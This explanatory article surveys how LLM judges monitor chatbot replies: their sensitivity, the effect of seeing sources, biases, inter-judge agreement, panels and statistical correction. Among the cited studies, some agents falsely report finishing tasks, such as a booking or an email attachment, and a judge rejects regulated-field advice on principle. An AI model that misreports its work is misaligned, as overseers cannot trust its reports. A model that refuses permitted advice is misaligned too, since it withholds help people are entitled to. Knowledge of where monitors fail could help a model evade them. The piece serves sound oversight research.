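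The test had only 100 correct runs, though, so the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate extends up to 3.6%, or about 36,000 false alarms a month in the running example. The judge also missed problems in the reply while checking the steps. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to some of the replies. The judge flagged one of the four every time, but flagged the other three in only 1 of 42 cases.

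### An ordering chatbot that never failed its check

The ordering chatbot in *Catching One in Five* serves a coffee brand in Singapore. Its built-in check missed most of the problems that people found. The researchers tested the chatbot on generated conversations in English and Mandarin, most of which had five to nine customer messages. An analyst read every message and the record of the chatbot's actions, and counted a problem as systematic only if it recurred.

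In the first batch, the analyst found nine systematic problems, and the check had caught two of them (22%). The 95% interval is wide, from 6% to 55%, because there were so few problems. In a batch of 100 conversations, the check reported no failures, while the analyst found 23 distinct faults. These 100 conversations appear from their numbering to include the first batch, so the check probably caught the two problems through the judge's log of low scores and not through the final pass-or-fail verdict.

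The check did best on faults visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language. It did worst on faults that involved several messages:

- The chatbot placed an order without a clear confirmation, or wouldn't accept one.
- It added items to the cart that nobody had requested.
- It stayed stuck in a handover to staff after the customer had said "never mind".
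- It lost track of which order the customer was confirming.

In one conversation, a customer asked what a flat white cost, how much caffeine it contained and whether it was stronger than a latte, then wrote "ok cool, just confirm my order". A judge that sees only the final reply can't check whether the chatbot confirmed the right drink at the price it had quoted.

However, isolation explains only part of this result, probably the smaller part. A conversation counted as a failure only if the chatbot crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule, so nothing the judge wrote could change the final verdict. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of these notes described faults with confirmations or the cart. Its criteria had no category for such faults, so it filed 113 of them under "brand voice", and none made a conversation count as a failure.

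The zero therefore mostly reflects how the operator had connected the system, and no statistical correction can turn it into an estimate of the number of faults. Nobody compared the judge's notes with the analyst's findings, so the judge's own sensitivity could be much higher than 22%. Its false-alarm rate is also unknown, and a judge that records a possible bug in 57% of conversations may raise many false alarms.

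The researchers suggest adding the missing categories, letting a low score fail a conversation, and showing the judge the cart before and after each message. They haven't tested these changes, but they predict that new categories alone would do little to catch faults that develop over several messages. The test conversations included more of these difficult cases than ordinary traffic would, so the check would probably miss a smaller share of faults in real use.

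The analyst's own count is probably too low. When two people independently read 80 of the conversations, one found faults in 15 and the other in nine, with eight in common.

### A cheaper judge with the source beats a better one without it

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, used seven public datasets to measure how much a judge's verdicts depend on the material it sees. In the main comparisons, they changed only the material and kept the model and instructions the same. In one example, a chatbot retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then replied that they didn't give enough information to determine the cost. Without the passages, the judge found no error in any of three runs. When given the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

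The table shows some of the results as balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Guessing gives 0.5.

| What the judge assessed | Without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 claims about documents, three judges | 0.565–0.587 | 0.775–0.795 |
| Sentences in news summaries | 0.565 | 0.769 |
| Answers to factual questions | 0.645 | 0.852 |
| Replies in dialogues | 0.614 | 0.639 |
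| Summaries of long documents | 0.689 | 0.700 |

The three judges in the first row were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Opus costs about 17 times as much as Gemini Flash per token read and ten times as much per token written. Yet the worst judge that saw the documents did far better than the best judge that didn't. On a second dataset, scored by its creators' method, the best isolated judge had an F1 of 0.217, while the worst of the informed judges had 0.336.

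These are the study's most reliable comparisons, because they use existing labels. On another test, the source appeared to help a lot or not at all, depending on how the researchers matched the judge's complaints to known errors. Before running the experiments, the researchers wrote down predictions in 83 parts. They tested 81 of these parts, of which 50 went in the expected direction and 32 met the numerical target.

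Seeing the source barely helped the judge with dialogues, which is discouraging for chatbot operators. It barely helped with long documents either, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge couldn't make use of so much text.

Even the large gain in the first row doesn't make a judge accurate enough to find rare failures. Giving the judge the documents cut its false-alarm rate from 43% to 15%. These rates and the balanced accuracies imply that, without the documents, the judge was about a third more likely to flag an unsupported claim than a supported one, and with them nearly five times as likely. The check in the running example, which has 8% precision, is 900 times as likely to flag a bad reply as a good one. Ordinary replies are probably easier to judge than these claims, but the difference between the two ratios is very large.

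### Rewriting good replies on bad advice

Some systems ask the chatbot to revise replies that the judge criticises, so a false alarm can make a good reply worse. Kumar and colleagues measured this on three tasks whose results a program could check. The table gives the share of requirements met or answers correct after one revision.

| Feedback to the chatbot | Following instructions | Factual questions | Arithmetic problems |
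|---|---|---|---|
| Before any revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Only an order to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| An isolated judge's comments | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| An informed judge's comments | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| A perfect checker's report | 90% | 81% | 91% |

In the first task, the isolated judge's comments led the chatbot to fix 90 unmet requirements and break 331 it had met. Without comments, it fixed 98 and broke 56. Repeating the process on a smaller set of replies lowered the share of requirements met from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

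That test was harsher than most real systems because the isolated judge saw none of the user's instructions. In a more realistic version, the judge saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements, which might be in a system prompt. Revising with its comments still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 percentage points, while an order to revise without comments raised it by about 6. In the factual task, the judge saw the question and lacked only the source. Its comments lowered the score about as much as an order to revise without comments did, so revising itself may have caused most of the drop.

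The benefit of informed comments depended on the judge. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash, informed comments clearly raised scores on all three tasks, while the isolated judge's comments still lowered them.

In the running example, suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of good replies and one rewrite in 20 introduces a fault. The system would then create about 500 bad replies a month, five times as many as there were originally. An operator whose judge sees only the reply should therefore send the flags to people rather than use them to trigger rewrites.

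### When the judge has the right answer and still gets it wrong

Many teams keep a collection of approved answers and could give the judge one to compare with each reply. On news summaries, Kumar and colleagues found that showing the judge a correct summary written by a person, beside the article, reduced its balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618. The judge flagged 70% of correct sentences, up from 31% with the article alone. It apparently treated a sentence as unsupported if the summary didn't mention it, even though a summary can leave out many true facts.

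On factual questions with one correct answer, however, giving the judge that answer raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919. So an approved answer should help a judge check the length of a returns period, but it could lead the judge to reject a good explanation of how to choose a coat.

A judge may also disregard the reference answer it is given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answers to questions with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade by them. If the correct answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon and the replacement was "Joyce John II", a judge that followed its instructions would accept a reply naming Joyce John II and reject one naming Buffon. The table shows accuracy on science questions, with replacements drawn at random from the same dataset.

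| Judge | Correct answer supplied | Wrong answer supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The judges' main mistake was rejecting replies that matched the supplied answer. They were evidently relying on their own beliefs, because the drop almost disappeared when the replacement was something the judge believed. Stronger instructions to follow the supplied answer reduced GPT-4o's drop from 49 points to 34. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66 points, although step-by-step reasoning helped when the replacement was more plausible.

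Three things make this result less worrying. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, so the problem may be mostly solved in newer judges. Many of the replacements were absurd, such as "Joyce John II", and a person might also hesitate to mark them as correct. The drops were also smaller for facts that change quickly, and a shop's prices and policies are more like those than like facts that rarely change.

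The risk is probably greatest for rules that differ from common practice. If a shop counts its 30 days from the order date, the judge may count them from delivery and pass a wrong reply. The operator can test this by putting a few unusual rules in the judge's prompt and checking whether the verdicts follow them.

### How much the missing information recovers

People who favour judges can fairly reply that most of these problems are avoidable, because the operator chooses what to put in the judge's prompt and usually has the missing material. Mohammadi's judge detected none of the hidden faults at first, but all of them once it received the steps and suitable instructions.

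Records of tool calls help most when a chatbot claims to have done something. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that told a user their travel booking was complete and added two flights to their calendar without verifying the booking. In another case, an agent wrote that it had attached a handbook to an email, but its request to the email program contained no attachment. A judge with the record of tool calls caught the missing attachment and could generally identify false claims of success.

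The form of a record matters too. In an example from *AT-AT* (2026), a customer demanded a full refund for a flight he or she claimed to have booked ten hours earlier, but the booking was about 13 days old. An airline agent that had the booking date and the current date, but not the time elapsed, accepted the claim and refunded the ticket. A second agent refused because its lookup tool had calculated that 321 hours had passed and that the booking was outside the 24-hour limit. These were agents, not judges, but a judge could easily make the same mistake, so it makes sense to let a program do the subtraction.

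A check that uses the operator's rules can also find faults in runs that ended well. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes AgentPex, a system that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks the stored run against them. In one airline case, the final booking was correct, but AgentPex marked the run down from 100 to 85 because the agent had broken procedure, for example by not verifying its changes.

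A judge may need specialist criteria to check replies in a specialist field. In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), GPT judges found only 9.3% of the invented statements in a mental-health chatbot's replies, with an F1 of 0.17. The researchers attribute this to a lack of guidance from the field. Their own method, which builds in human expertise, had an F1 of 0.72.

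Giving the judge more material doesn't always help. When Kumar and colleagues gave it a source that belonged to a different question, its false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, the judge kept 98% of the sensitivity it had with the full text but made slightly more false complaints. If this held for a chatbot whose judge reads 15,000 tokens of documents per reply, the monthly bill with Sonnet 5.5 would fall from $31,000 to about $4,300, plus the cost of finding those sentences. Requiring the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for every complaint reduced false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

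Another remedy is to split the reply into claims and check each one. *HalluScan* (2026) scores a reply by the share of its claims that the judge finds supported. A reply with nine supported claims and one invented refund promise would score 0.9, so an operator looking for costly mistakes should flag any unsupported claim rather than set a threshold on the score.

In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two judges checked individual claims in this way. Of 46 claims that a person had labelled unsupported, Gemini-3 Flash missed none and GPT-5.2 missed one. They wrongly flagged three to five of the 55 supported claims. However, the researchers had chosen the sample so that Gemini passed about half the claims and flagged the other half. The person found none of the about 50 claims it passed to be unsupported, but by the rule of three, up to 6% of all the claims it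 passes could still be unsupported. If Gemini passes most claims, the unsupported claims it misses could outnumber those it catches.

Judges can also search for evidence. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a judge first tries to give a verdict from its own knowledge. If its uncertainty is above a threshold, it searches the web and tries again, and if it is still too uncertain, it gives no verdict. The method uses labelled examples to set both thresholds so that the share of wrong verdicts stays below a chosen limit. With a limit of 20%, a 14-billion-parameter judge assessed about 45% of trivia answers without searching.

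That kind of limit isn't much use for finding rare failures, because a judge that rated every reply good would easily meet it. A web search also can't show whether a particular customer received a refund. To check that, the judge needs access to the order system, which creates privacy risks.

Two checks can reach very different conclusions even with all the records. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a judge that saw every tool call with a fixed rule for whether an answer was grounded in the tool results. Over 1,917 runs, the judge accepted 6.4% of the answers and the rule accepted 20.9%. They gave the same verdict in 77.6% of cases, so at least one of them was wrong in the other 22.4%. These figures imply that fewer than four in ten of the answers the judge accepted also passed the rule.

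### What no log contains

Some facts never enter the operator's records, so a judge that sees those records will miss them too. In a test from *From Evidence to Action* (2026), an agent had to assess a request to backdate a subscription refund. Its search of the cancellation records was complete but found nothing. The correct outcome was to defer the decision, but the agent reported that the refund should be blocked. A customer might have cancelled by phone and spoken to someone who forgot to record it.

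Whether advice is harmful can depend on facts about the user that the transcript doesn't contain. The judge in *The Severance Problem* (2026) received a profile of the person asking, which it could use to recognise harmful advice. An operator rarely has such a profile, and collecting one just to check replies would be hard to justify. Without one, neither a judge nor a risk classifier can tell that a user is on dialysis if the user doesn't mention it.

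Records can also be wrong. As *Willful Disobedience* notes, a tool call can fail silently or return outdated results. A payment log may still show a refund issued on Tuesday after the bank rejected it on Wednesday. And if the chatbot promises that a parcel will arrive on Friday, no record can contradict the promise until then.

A judge limited to "good" or "bad" has to guess about replies like these, so its prompt should also allow "can't tell". If 1% of the replies in the running example got that verdict, the operator would have 10,000 a month, too many to follow up individually. It could instead ask a random sample of the customers who were promised refunds whether the money arrived. Unsuitable advice is easier to prevent than to correct, because the chatbot can ask about kidney problems before it recommends three litres of water a day.

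## How far a judge agrees with itself, with other judges and with people

A judge can give different verdicts when it checks the same reply twice, and other judges or people may disagree with it, even when it has the whole conversation, the policy and the order records. Studies often report the percentage of verdicts that match, but when bad replies are rare, that percentage can be high even for poor judges.

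### What 97% agreement can hide

Suppose two judges read the same 1,000 replies and each flags 20 of them, but only four replies are on both lists.

| | Judge B flags | Judge B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A flags | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Judge A passes | 16 | 964 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The judges agree on 968 replies, or 96.8%. But two programs that each flagged 20 replies at random would agree on 96.08% on average, because both would pass a reply 0.98 × 0.98 of the time and both would flag it 0.02 × 0.02 of the time. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could be:

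κ = (0.968 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.18

When two judges each flag the same small number of replies, kappa is close to the share of one judge's flagged replies that the other also flags, here four out of 20. That share is more useful to an operator than the 96.8% agreement rate, because the operator acts on the flags.

Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for any number of judges and allows for missing verdicts. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Here it is 1 − 3.2/3.92, or 0.18 again.

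Both measures become unstable when nearly every reply gets the same verdict. If two judges each flag one of 1,000 replies, kappa is 1 when they flag the same reply and about 0 when they flag different ones, even though they still agree on 99.8% of replies in the second case. If neither flags anything, kappa is undefined. A low value based on a few flags is therefore weak evidence of inconsistency.

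Kappa also depends on how common bad replies are. Take two judges that each catch 90% of bad replies and wrongly flag 1% of good ones, with independent errors. On a test set that is half bad replies, their kappa is 0.80. In the running example it is below 0.01, because almost all their flags are false alarms and the two judges rarely raise the same ones. An operator that measures kappa on a balanced test set shouldn't expect a similar value on live traffic.

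### Six judges in six languages

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges give the same verdict when a reply is translated or reworded. They had GPT-4o mini answer 300 requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, and 56 requests about violence and other obvious harms. They then used Google Translate to translate the questions and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. Six judges answered yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it was safe, was helpful or included warnings.

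The table shows how consistently each judge decided whether a reply was safe across the six languages.

| Judge | Advice: agreement | Advice: alpha | Violence: agreement | Violence: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.3% | 0.46 | 94.7% | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | Undefined | 84.6% | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 0.58 | 93.8% | 0.76 |
| Command A | 98.67% | 0.09 | 94.6% | 0.37 |
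| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.1% | 0.51 | 97.4% | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.8% | 0.29 | 95.5% | 0.75 |

On advice, Claude Haiku 4.5 has the lowest raw agreement but the highest alpha. It called most of the advice unsafe but passed some of it, so its verdicts could vary. GPT-4o mini gave the same verdict every time, so its agreement is perfect, but this doesn't show that it can tell safe advice from unsafe.

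Command A's figures imply that it gave its rarer verdict, presumably "unsafe", in about 13 of 1,800 cases. When it gave that verdict in one language, it gave the same verdict in any other language only about 10% of the time. That consistency is poor, but 13 verdicts are too few to say much about the judge.

The judges were more consistent about violence than about advice. This may be because GPT-4o mini mostly refused the violent requests or answered with standard disclaimers, and a refusal is easy to recognise in any language.

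Different judges also disagreed about advice. In English, they gave the same safety verdict 74% of the time, with an alpha of −0.04, slightly worse than chance. On violence, they agreed 92% of the time, with an alpha of 0.60. Haiku was stricter about advice, and its stated reason was that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields at all. The other judges mostly accepted the advice, so the disagreement was partly about what "safe" means.

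Gemini called the Hindi version of one reply unsafe because it lacked a warning, but passed the English original, which lacked the same warning. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read some of its verdicts and found it better at recognising appropriate content than at noticing omissions. A judge with this weakness could pass a shop chatbot's reply that correctly states the refund period but omits the exception for sale items.

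The researchers also produced ten versions of each piece of advice in English that varied in tone, structure and length. On safety, alpha ranged from 0.08 for Command A to 0.65 for Haiku. Some of the changes made the advice sound more or less certain, which could reasonably affect whether it is safe.

Nobody labelled the replies, so a judge could be perfectly consistent in this study and wrong every time. The judges ran at their default settings, which usually include some randomness, and the study doesn't separate that randomness from the effect of language. Most of the six judges were small or older models, and current ones may do better.

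### Asking the same judge again

A language-model judge can give the same reply different scores because it usually picks each token at random, weighted by probability. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on scores by having 12 open models rate replies to 5,000 prompts, ten times each, at a temperature of 0.7. The most consistent judges gave their own most common score 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40–50% of the time.

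The scores also bunched near the top of the scale. Some judges gave an average of 7 to 8 out of 10 even to replies that the dataset marked as the worse of two. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 70B scored the better reply higher in 50% of pairs and tied the two replies in about 42%. On a scale from 1 to 10, ties fell to about 27%, but Llama 70B scored the worse reply higher in 12% of pairs, up from 7%.

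It is hard to set a threshold when a judge's scores bunch together. If most replies score 7 or 8, moving the threshold by one point could add hundreds of thousands of flags a month in the running example. The judge could also flag a reply near the threshold in one run and pass it in the next.

Girrbach and colleagues suggest averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, instead of having the judge pick a single number. If a judge gives a 60% probability to 8, 30% to 7 and 10% to 9, the score is 0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.1 × 9, or 7.8. This gives finer scores without picking one at random, and it raised average accuracy on paired replies by up to 5 percentage points. But the operator needs access to the probabilities, which some providers don't offer, and the score will still be wrong if the judge confidently misreads the policy.

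Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the most probable token, doesn't guarantee identical verdicts. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, had 11 judges decide which of two replies was safer, then ran the test again at a temperature of 0. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts and GPT-4o 3.1%, while one Mistral model changed none. A provider's servers process requests in varying groups, which slightly changes the calculations and can change the verdict when two options are almost equally probable.

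Overall, no model's share of wins changed by more than one percentage point. The same could happen when a judge checks single replies, so a stable flag rate from month to month doesn't show that the judge would flag the same replies again.

### Biases that matter when there is only one reply

One of the best-known biases, a preference for the first or second of two replies, can't affect a check on a single reply. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's more realistic test, swapping the order of two replies changed a model's share of wins by up to 29 percentage points, more than anything else they tried. Length, tone, layout and the model that wrote the reply could still affect a check on a single reply, although much of the evidence about them also comes from comparing pairs of replies.

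An operator could correct for a bias that raised every score equally by moving the threshold. A bias towards something that varies between replies, such as length, is worse because it changes which replies the judge flags.

An apology can change a judge's verdict. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant showed judges a reply next to a copy that added an apology and a refusal at the start. In one pair, both replies contained the same tweets claiming that "chemtrails" are real, but the copy first apologized and refused to write them. The right answer was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo almost always rated the apologetic copy safer. Another judge, Command R, tended to prefer the reply without the apology.

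The effect was much smaller when the two replies came from different models, where adding apologies to one model's replies changed its share of wins by at most 15 percentage points. The judges date from 2023 and 2024, and a judge that only checks whether a reply promises a refund may be less affected by an apology. But a shop's chatbot apologises constantly, so it is worth testing whether the judge passes more bad replies when they begin with "I'm sorry".

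The evidence on whether judges favour longer replies is mixed. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's realistic test, making replies longer without changing their meaning shifted the share of wins by less than 2.5 percentage points. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred longer replies, GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones. Operators therefore can't assume that a given judge favours longer replies, or apply the same correction to every model.

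In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested single replies, which makes their results more relevant to monitoring. They took a few items each from FORTRESS and HarmBench, two sets of potentially harmful requests, and from a collection of school essays. They changed the layout, wording or length of the text without changing its meaning. Four judges then gave yes-or-no verdicts on the replies to the harmful requests and scored the essays from 1 to 6. The table shows how often, on average, the judges gave the expected verdict or score.

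| Change | FORTRESS | HarmBench | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the same text repeated) | 83% | 68% | 38% |
| Layout (three versions) | 73–83% | 50–62% | 35–53% |
| Wording | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Longer | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Shorter | 73% | Not reported | 48% |

The judges made many mistakes even when nothing had changed, so the first row is the baseline for the others. Changing the layout lowered the result by 7 to 18 percentage points on HarmBench but by less on FORTRESS, where rewording lowered it more. On the essays, the judges did better with reworded text than with repeated text, which rewording should not cause. Each set had only ten or so items, so a few verdicts can produce differences like these.

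Dev and colleagues conclude that yes-or-no verdicts are more reliable than scores. They are probably right, but the comparison exaggerates the difference, because random guessing is right half the time on a yes-or-no question and only a sixth of the time on a six-point scale. The study's method may be its most useful lesson for operators, who can change only the layout or length of 50 of their own labelled replies and see which verdicts change.

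A judge may also favour replies written by its own model or a related one. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tests judges that handle images as well as text, found that judges tended to give their own replies higher average scores. *Judging the Judges* found no consistent preference for replies from the judge's own model family. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, GPT-4o mini gave the same judgement every time on advice it had written itself, but some unrelated judges were nearly as uniform.

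When an operator uses one model as both chatbot and judge, the judge can miss the chatbot's errors even if it doesn't favour its own replies. If the chatbot wrongly states that customers can always return goods within 30 days, the judge will probably accept the claim. A judge from another model family may help, but putting the correct policy in the prompt is a more direct remedy. These biases are accidental, but people can also write text deliberately to mislead a judge.

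### When judges do little better than guessing

Agreement with people matters more than consistency, because a judge can be consistently wrong. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study, judges picking the safer reply agreed with the majority of three trained annotators 62–71% of the time. The annotators had detailed instructions that the judges didn't receive, which probably explains part of the disagreement.

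A judge can also reach high agreement with people for the wrong reason. If most of the safe replies in a test begin with an apology, a judge that rates any reply with an apology as safe will agree with people most of the time. It will fail on a chatbot that apologises before giving bad advice.

This is *distribution shift*, in which live replies differ from those used to test a check. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how well four safety judges work under such a shift. The judges were specialised models, including Llama Guard 3, so they were closer to trained risk classifiers than to a general model with a shop's policy in its prompt. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests to four chatbot models, both directly and with several methods designed to overcome refusals, and had people rate the replies from 1 (harmless) to 5 (harmful).

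On a selection of replies, half of them harmful and half harmless, the judges' average accuracy was between 53% and 57% (the figure differs between parts of the paper), where guessing would give 50%. Changing the threshold didn't help much. For one judge and one chatbot model, the probability that a harmful reply scored higher than a harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on how the researchers made the request.

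The paper's label counts are inconsistent. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies and paid workers labelled 4,272, which adds up to the 6,642 in the abstract, but another passage gives 6,442. The paper also gives the harmful replies as "1437, 78%" and the harmless ones as "5205, 22%". The percentages must be swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The paper's statement that ratings become rarer from harmless to harmful supports this. The results above come from the balanced selection of 2,746 replies, so this error doesn't change them.

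The choice of replies matters much more. People labelled only replies that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. This saved them from reading huge numbers of obvious refusals, but it also removed the easy cases. A judge that correctly passes 9,000 plain refusals and correctly judges 55% of another 1,000 difficult replies would be 95.5% accurate overall.

For the same reason, the study can't show how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed, or whether the four judges would have caught them. A reply was also labeled harmful if the model tried to comply, even partially or with false information. A judge that looked for usable instructions would therefore sometimes disagree with the labels even when it had read the reply correctly.

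The result is still a reason to doubt that one safety model can reliably check another's flags. Judged against the labels, 78% of StrongREJECT's flags were false alarms, and the four judges could barely tell them from the correct ones. Flags on a shop's chatbot may be easier to sort, because ordinary customers don't try to overcome refusals as these researchers did. An operator can test this by labelling a few hundred flags and comparing the second model's verdicts with the labels.

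### Clearer criteria

Judges should agree more when the question is more specific. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, the six judges agreed with an alpha of 0.90 in English on whether a reply to a violent request was a refusal, but 0.60 on whether it was safe. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking whether a reply contains a particular kind of harmful content instead of how safe it is.

But definitions can't settle every case. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) distinguish ambiguity from vagueness in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and an operator can say which it means. "Tall" is vague because it has one meaning but no exact height at which it begins to apply. The online shop's rule against disparaging other companies is also vague. "Their coats are terrible" clearly breaks it, but "Their coats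 are cheaper, though ours last longer" may not. A longer definition would only move the uncertainty to other sentences.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that forcing a verdict on such a reply leaves the decision to the model and hides that a decision was needed. Agreement among several judges would make this even easier to overlook. They describe a system that checks each case against several wordings of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the case to the people who write the policy, who may then clarify the policy.

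Their paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiment, so it doesn't show how many borderline cases the method would find. Running five wordings on only the 1,090 flagged replies in the running example would cost about $22 with Sonnet 5.5, compared with $20,000 for all million replies. However, this would miss any borderline reply that the judge passed.

### Repeated runs and panels

Running a judge several times and taking the majority verdict reduces random variation but reinforces the judge's usual verdict, whether or not it is right. If a judge flags a particular bad reply in 80% of runs, the majority of three runs will flag it about 90% of the time. If the judge flags the reply in only 30% of runs, the majority will flag it about 22% of the time.

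The operator could instead flag a reply if any of the three runs flags it. That would catch the second reply 66% of the time, but if each run wrongly flagged a random 0.1% of good replies, false alarms would rise from about 1,000 to 3,000 a month. Repeated runs are more useful for finding replies whose verdict keeps changing and which therefore need a person's attention.

A panel of different judges can correct mistakes that one judge makes every time, if the others don't share them. But the best models seem to share many of their mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of replies. The three judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.56 on a general test and 0.60 on a safety test. By the earlier formula, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

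| Panel | Average judge, general | Majority, general | Average judge, safety | Majority, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 93.3% | 71% | 68.0% |
| Six leading models | 89% | 90.0% | 68% | 67.3% |
| The six and five small open models | 78% | 91.5% | 67% | 71.3% |

On the safety test, three judges that were each right 71% of the time and erred independently would reach the right majority verdict about 80% of the time. The real panel was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than its average member. Adding five weaker open models to the six leading ones helped because they made different mistakes, but the panel of 11 was only about as accurate as the average of GPT, Claude and Grok judging alone. Some of the test's labels may be wrong, in which case good judges that agreed on the right answer would appear to share an error.

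Other tests also found no clear advantage in using a panel over the best single judge. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the majority was right 77.7% of the time on one dataset, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone was right 84.2%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found no panel that clearly beat the best single judge on any of seven datasets. In Dev and colleagues' test on records of AI agents, the best panel of three was 91% accurate, the same as the best single judge.

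Those comparisons are slightly unfair to panels, because an operator doesn't know which judge is best until it has tested them on labelled replies. On another dataset in the nine-judge study, the majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 68% for the average member. A panel can therefore protect an operator from choosing a bad judge, but labelling some replies and using them to choose a good judge may work as well and cost less to run.

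Choosing panel members with opposite biases can also help. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant combined a judge that preferred the first reply, one that preferred the second, and a third that was hardly affected by apologies. This panel was much less biased than most single judges, though order and apologies still influenced it. A panel cannot cancel a bias that all its members share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that language models' ratings of a text's wordiness correlated at 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

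A panel's disagreements may be more useful than its majority verdicts. In the nine-judge study, all the judges gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items and were right about 91% of those. On the other 681, the majority was right about 63% of the time, so sending split decisions to people would focus their effort on the harder cases. But the judges all gave the same wrong answer on 29 items, which a reviewer who read only the split decisions would miss.

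## Measuring and correcting what the automated checks miss

An operator who knows how often an automated check makes mistakes can correct its estimate of how many replies are bad, just as someone who knows that a thermometer reads two degrees too high can subtract two degrees. When bad replies are rare, though, the operator has to know the error rates very precisely. The correction also doesn't help anyone find the particular replies that the check missed.

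### Working back from the flagged share

The flagged share combines correct flags and false alarms. If π is the prevalence, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, then

flagged share = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (flagged share + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The Rogan–Gladen correction dates from 1978 and is often used for medical screening tests. If a judge flags 3% of a million replies and has a sensitivity of 0.6, the corrected rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity.

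| Specificity | Corrected prevalence | Bad replies in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.98 | 1.7% | 17,000 |
| 0.99 | 3.4% | 34,000 |

To measure the specificity, a team might run the judge on 500 replies that people have labelled good. If it wrongly flags 10 of them, the estimate is 0.98, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.964 to 0.989. The corrected prevalence could then be anything from 0 to 3.2%. (At the lower end the formula gives a negative number, because a judge with that specificity would flag more than 3% of replies even if all of them were good.)

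The problem is worse when bad replies are rarer. The check in the running example has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, and flags 1,090 replies. From these figures, the formula correctly gives 100 bad replies. If the team thought the specificity was 99.91%, it would get 211, and if it thought 99.89%, it would get a negative number. The team would need about 384,000 labelled good replies to measure the specificity to within 0.01 percentage points.

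The correction can't help if a check flags nothing. With a specificity of 1, the formula gives a prevalence of zero whether the sensitivity is 90% or 5%, and with any lower specificity it gives a negative number. For a check that can never flag anything, like the one on the coffee-ordering chatbot that reported no failures, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. As with canaries, a month without flags is informative only if the operator has separate evidence of the check's sensitivity.

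### The margin of error on a corrected figure

A corrected figure needs a margin of error that includes the uncertainty about the judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for it. They count correct answers instead of bad ones, which swaps sensitivity and specificity. In the terms used here, the variance of the corrected prevalence is approximately

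[ F(1 − F)/n + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m_good + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m_bad ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

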